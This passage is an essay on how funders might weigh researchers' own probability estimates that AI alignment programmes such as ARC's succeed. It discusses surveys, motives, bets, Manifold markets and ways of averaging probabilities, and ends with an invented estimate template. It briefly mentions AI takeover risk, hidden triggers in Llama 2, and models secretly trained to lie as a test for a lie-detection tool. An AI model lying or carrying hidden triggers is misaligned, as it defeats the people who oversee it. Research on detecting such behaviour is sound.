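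Estimates can also differ between audiences for reasons unrelated to motives. The 2020 survey found an average estimate of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Another anonymous survey, run by a MIRI employee, found an average of about 40% for one caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, which should be less likely because it is a narrower outcome. Five of the 27 people who named their employer in the MIRI employee's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. Those five gave an average answer of 80%. The 2020 survey also offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Both surveys were anonymous, so the gap is little evidence of what people were willing to admit in public.

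People may speak more freely after they leave a post. After leaving ARC, Matolcsi put its chances at about 0%, and in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he thanks ARC for supporting his critical posts. That support suggests good faith, since an organisation trying to mislead recruits would be unlikely to help a former employee warn them, but it doesn't show that 10% is correct. People who leave are also a biased sample, because those who have lost faith are the most likely to leave, and they may want to justify their decision. The best comparison is between the same person's estimates before and after leaving, but Matolcsi does not appear to have published an estimate while he was at ARC.

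Choosing a job means giving up more than stating an estimate does, but the choice usually reveals only a minimum for the person's private estimate. Christiano gave up other options to run ARC, which he thought might reduce takeover risk by 0.4 percentage points, assuming a 10% chance of success. Suppose his best alternative would have reduced it by 0.2 points. If ARC's effect is proportional to its chance of success, he should prefer ARC at any chance above 5%, so his choice is as consistent with a private estimate of 6% as with one of 30%. People also choose jobs because they like the work, the colleagues or the pay.

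Bets have a similar weakness. A proponent who claims a 10% chance of success but privately believes 5% might stake $100 to win $900. The expected loss is $50, because a 5% chance of winning $900 is worth $45 and a 95% chance of losing $100 costs $95. The bet is still worthwhile as advertising if it helps to bring in $50,000 of donations. A sincere proponent might refuse the same bet because it could take decades to settle, or because the winnings would be worthless if AI killed everyone. Bets on research milestones avoid most of these problems, provided that the stakes are large enough for losing to matter to the proponent.

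A proponent can also say in advance which results would make them stop. Davidad did something similar when he told colleagues that he would probably not fund any team in the main phase of his own programme. Christiano's hope of an early answer about ARC is only a forecast and does not commit him to stopping.

It is easier to make such a commitment than to keep it. Sweden's government must approve each transport project at three stages before construction begins, and can cancel it at any of them. Yet Eliasson found that when the national plan is revised every four years, usually fewer than a handful of projects are dropped, and often none. He argues that this encourages people to understate costs, because a project that gets into the plan is almost certain to stay there. A promise to stop is therefore more convincing if a funder holds back later payments until the result is known. Even so,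 an insincere proponent can choose a stopping condition that will probably never be met. A sincere proponent may also refuse to name one, because a failed experiment could suggest a better approach.

### Why a motive can't set the size of the correction

Road and rail promoters have much the same reason to exaggerate future traffic. Yet in the forecasts Flyvbjerg reports, actual traffic averaged 51% below the forecast for rail and about 10% above it for roads. Competition for funding may be weaker for roads, which could explain part of the difference. But someone who knew only that both groups wanted their projects approved could not have predicted either number.

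A motive is therefore a reason to check a figure, but it doesn't show how wrong the figure is. Halving Christiano's 10% because he was recruiting is no better justified than doubling it because he may have been modest. Critics have motives too, and ignoring everyone with a stake in the answer would exclude most of the people who understand the work.

In Christiano's case, the tests give no good reason to think that he privately believes something other than 10%. Self-selection is a reason to suspect that his honest estimate is too high, but it doesn't show whether a funder should use 5% or 8% instead. To decide that, the funder would need estimates from people who understand ARC's research and decided not to join.

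## Combining a self-estimate with outside estimates

Outsiders may notice what a proponent overlooks. Critics with technical knowledge can look for flaws in a plan without having a stake in its success. Grant evaluators have read many other proposals and know how the ones they funded turned out. Surveys combine estimates from many people, whose errors partly cancel, though few will have studied any one programme. Prediction markets reward anyone who corrects a wrong price, regardless of how they learned it was wrong.

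Outsiders have published very few numerical estimates. No grant evaluator or survey appears to have given odds of success for MIRI, guaranteed safe AI, ARC or Wentworth's plan, and most critics describe their doubts in words. Matolcsi puts ARC's odds at about 0%, and there is also a small prediction market on ARC.

### What the markets are predicting

On Manifold, people bet play money called mana on questions that other users write, and their bets set a price that serves as a probability. An undated copy of Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* has the price at 26%. Heuristic arguments are the form ARC wanted its explanations to take: reasoning that makes a mathematical claim convincing without proving it. The question's author will answer YES if any of these is publicly clear on 1 January 2027:

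- The work has led to a broadly applicable way of eliciting latent knowledge, or of noticing when a model reaches its usual answer for an unusual reason.
- It has led to a method of verifying AI models that is the best available in some important respect.
- ARC has formalised heuristic arguments, and a large AI company has publicly described the theory as central to part of its research.
- The agenda has failed, but its by-products or work it inspired have led to an advance of this kind.
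- Christiano has publicly said something to the effect that the work substantially advanced alignment.

A technique that works in toy settings but can't find hidden triggers in Llama 2, a language model from 2023, would count as NO.

Most of these outcomes are much easier to achieve than ARC's own goal, which requires automatic explanations of trained networks and accurate answers to questions that sampling can't settle. But the market's deadline is stricter, so if ARC reached its goal in 2028, before broadly superhuman AI, that would be a success under Christiano's estimate but not under the market's terms. The 26% therefore doesn't show that traders were more optimistic than he is. Even Matolcsi could have accepted the 26%, since he wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that there was a "decent chance" of some useful technique coming out of the research.

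The price is also poor evidence. Only five people had traded, for a total of 51 mana. Manifold offers new users 1,000 mana, so one newcomer could have outbid all of them. The copy is undated, so the price may be long out of date.

Manifold's market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* attracted 163 traders, but they disagreed about what they were betting on. A YES required something as important for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was for deep learning. One example was finding the part of GPT-3 that does addition and editing it to make particular mistakes. A commenter objected that this would be impressive but would not do much to solve alignment. The market would also resolve NO if the Superalignment team dissolved first, which it did in May 2024. The result is therefore evidence about OpenAI's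 commitment, but weak evidence about whether the research could have worked.

Two smaller markets have tracked interim progress. In December 2022 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda listed 200 open problems, and traders on Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) forecast how many researchers would work on. Despite the market's title, any problem with work listed against it counted, solved or not. At one point the eight traders' estimate was 23%. The answer was 14%, or 28 problems, so these outsiders had been too optimistic.

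The other, Manifold's *Will the problem of heuristic arguments still be an open problem*, was about whether anyone would formalise heuristic arguments by 2026 without also accepting spurious ones. Jacob Hilton of ARC confirmed that nobody had, so a market meant to provide an outside view relied on an insider for its answer. The result is weak evidence against ARC's present plan, because Matolcsi reports that ARC had already made the general formalisation a low priority.

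For the other programmes, the closest thing to outside odds is Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a market on what the reason will be. With 559 traders, the price was 7% for a worldwide halt lasting until people can enhance their own intelligence, which is close to what MIRI now wants. A delay long enough to solve alignment was at 5%, and something like today's training methods simply working was at 17%. Like Furcas's 50% for MIRI in 2013, these figures assume a good outcome, so the overall chances of success are lower.

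The question doesn't close until 2200, so traders gain little by correcting an implausible price. In a version that let Manifold users add their own answers, the top two were "We create a truth economy" at 15% and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" at 14%. The original comes with a warning that splitting good outcomes into 15 stories can make them seem more likely than they are, the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy.

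Vague wording is also a problem. Manifold's market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* had a price of 33%. It leaves the meaning of "solved" to general agreement among researchers, who disagree about what full understanding would mean.

A price set by five traders deserves about as much trust as the opinions of five strangers, but prediction markets on alignment could improve. A commenter on *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work* wanted expert forecasters to make a living from these markets, perhaps with a subsidy, and researchers to routinely bet thousands on them.

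### What outsiders may not know

A proponent may have good evidence that nobody else has seen. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he had a lot to say about why ARC might succeed and planned to publish more of it over the following months, so readers had to judge his 10% estimate before seeing all his reasons.

Outsiders may also be judging an old version of the plan. ARC wrote in 2026 that the two most recent public descriptions of its plan, one of which was Matolcsi's critique, were missing much of what it now considers central. Matolcsi's 0% estimate is for the plan as he knew it in January 2025.

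It isn't clear how well Matolcsi knew that plan. He worked at ARC for 15 months and saw its unpublished research, but never managed to describe the agenda in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he writes that either the research direction is "fundamentally unsound" or he still misunderstands some of the basics. Someone who had taken part in ARC's discussions replied that Matolcsi might be missing only the finer details, but that without those details nobody could tell whether his objections were fatal.

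Matolcsi disagreed, because friends who knew nothing about ARC had come up with the same objections within minutes. When he said that ARC wanted to explain everything a model does, they asked what it would mean for an argument to explain a behaviour, and he couldn't answer. Christiano and Xu had given him answers that sounded convincing at the time, but he could never reproduce them. He couldn't tell whether he was failing to follow sound arguments or cleverer people were deluding themselves.

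If strangers think of an objection within minutes, ARC already knows about it, so hearing it again should hardly change anyone's estimate. But if only two people can answer it, outsiders have no good way to check the answer. The best response is a result that outsiders can check without following the argument, such as an explanation of the AlgZoo networks.

Matolcsi also corrected his earlier statement that he had become sceptical by the time he left. He had been very sceptical from the beginning, for largely the same reasons. His figure is therefore closer to an outsider's first impression that 15 months of access to the work did not change.

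### Averaging 10% and 1%

Suppose a proponent gives a programme a 10% chance of success, a critic gives it 1%, and both mean exactly the same event. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post about combining forecasts, uses the same two numbers. The simplest method is to average them:

(10% + 1%) / 2 = 5.5%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

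√(1/9 × 1/99) ≈ 0.0335,

which is a probability of 0.0335 / 1.0335, or about 3.2%.

Averaging the probabilities is right if exactly one of the two people is correct and each is equally likely to be. For a funder, there is then a 50% chance that the grant is worth ten times as much as the critic thinks, and the 5.5% average reflects that chance.

The geometric mean of the odds suits combining estimates from people who have weighed similar evidence and reached different judgements. It did better than simple averaging in two large comparisons of forecasting methods. It also handles new evidence consistently, so if a result doubles both people's odds, the combined odds double too.

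However, the geometric mean can be badly misleading when one of the probabilities is tiny. If one surveyor gives a house a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one chance in ten trillion, the geometric mean is about one in three million, yet the house is too dangerous to sleep in. Matolcsi's "about 0%" creates the same problem. If it means one in a thousand, combining it with Christiano's 10% gives about 1%. If it means one in a billion, the result is about 0.001%. The simple average is about 5% either way. An estimate of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates were.

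Matolcsi's own dilemma suggests a better way to use his figure. He called the 0% his inside view, so it leaves out the chance that he has misunderstood the plan. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 70% chance that he is right and the plan cannot work, and a 30% chance that he has missed something and Christiano's 10% is correct. The funder's estimate should then be 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 3%. This may be too low, because Christiano's 10% presumably already allows for the plan being unsound. If Christiano privately thinks there is a 50% chance that the plan is unsound, his 10% implies a 20% chance of success for a sound plan. Replacing the 10% with 20% raises the funder's estimate to 6%.

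The weights matter even more than the method:

| Weight on the proponent's 10% | Weight on the critic's 1% | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 3.25% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 75% | 25% | 7.75% | 5.8% |

A funder with the 4% threshold from the earlier example would reject the grant with the first set of weights and approve it with the last, whichever method it used. With equal weights, the decision would depend on the method. The funder should then admit that the decision is close, rather than choose a formula and treat its answer as exact.

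Good reasons to give someone's estimate more weight include a record of accurate forecasts about research, familiarity with the current plan and having little to gain from the answer. The last two often conflict, since the people who know a plan best usually work on it.

Combining estimates can also count the same doubt twice. Christiano argued with Matolcsi for more than a year, so his 10% may already reflect some of Matolcsi's objections. A funder who halves a proponent's figure to correct for self-selection and then averages it with a critic's may be correcting the same error twice. Similarly, five critics who have all read the same post are not five independent sources.

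### When averaging is a mistake

These methods work only if the estimates are for the same event. Christiano's 10% and the market's 26% are for different outcomes with different deadlines, so their average, 18%, does not estimate the probability of any particular event.

The error can even reverse who seems more optimistic. Suppose a critic gives ARC a 1% chance of preventing an AI takeover. This looks much more pessimistic than Christiano's 10% for technical success, but his own figures imply only about a 0.4% chance that ARC prevents a takeover, so the critic is more optimistic than he is. In Christiano's example, technical success gives ARC about a 4% chance of being what prevents a takeover (0.4% / 10%). If the critic agrees with that, their 1% implies a 25% chance of technical success (1% / 4%). The two estimates of technical success then average 17.5%, more than three times the 5.5%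 from averaging the original figures.

Estimates can also be conditional on different things, which is easier to miss. One Manifold user who wrote a question about an alignment research direction was inclined to cancel all bets if AI killed everyone before the deadline. The market price would then reflect the chance of success given that people survive, so it would overstate the unconditional chance of success.

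Asking the five questions used for MIRI's figures will reveal most of these mismatches. If the two estimates cannot be converted into chances of the same event, it is better to report both than to combine them.

### A template for a usable self-estimate

Outsiders could do much of this work more reliably if proponents published more than a single number. The table shows what a full self-estimate might contain for an invented group building a tool to detect when a language model gives an answer it internally represents as false.

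| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Event | The tool catches 95% of the lies told by three companies' leading models, after outside testers secretly train copies of them to lie. It wrongly flags no more than 1% of honest answers. |
| Deadline | 31 December 2029, or the arrival of AI that makes the group's work obsolete, if that comes first |
| Probability and conditions | 9% outright, or 18% if the companies give the group access to their models' weights |
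| Counterfactual share | 40%, the chance that nobody else would have built an equivalent tool in time |
| Main premises, each assuming the ones before it | Models represent truth in a form that one method can find: 60%. The method works on much larger models: 50%. Three companies grant access: 50%. The group finishes in time: 60%. |
| Interim forecasts | By June 2027 the tool passes the test on one small model: 50%. By December 2027 it also passes, unchanged, on a second company's model: 30%. |
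| Interests declared | The author leads the group, takes a salary from it and is asking funders for $4 million. Two researchers who studied the plan and declined to join gave the same event 5% and 2%. |
| What would lower the figure | Missing the June 2027 target would reduce it to 3%. Refusals from the companies would reduce it to almost nothing. |

Readers can check that the estimates are consistent. The probabilities of the four premises multiply to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 9%. If missing the June target reduces the overall estimate to 3%, reaching it must raise it to 15%, since 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 15% = 9%. The chance that the group succeeds and nobody else would have done so in time is 0.09 × 0.40, or 3.6%. A funder would still have to estimate how much such a tool would reduce the danger.

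The two people who declined to join also estimated the probability of the same event, so a funder can combine all three estimates. With equal weights, the average is 5.3% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.5%, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

The premises also help show where the researcher who said 2% disagrees with the group. If the researcher accepts the group's estimates for the last three premises, they must give the first about a 13% chance, compared with the group's 60%. The researcher and the group should then expect very different results from the small-model test in June 2027, and each could publish a forecast now.
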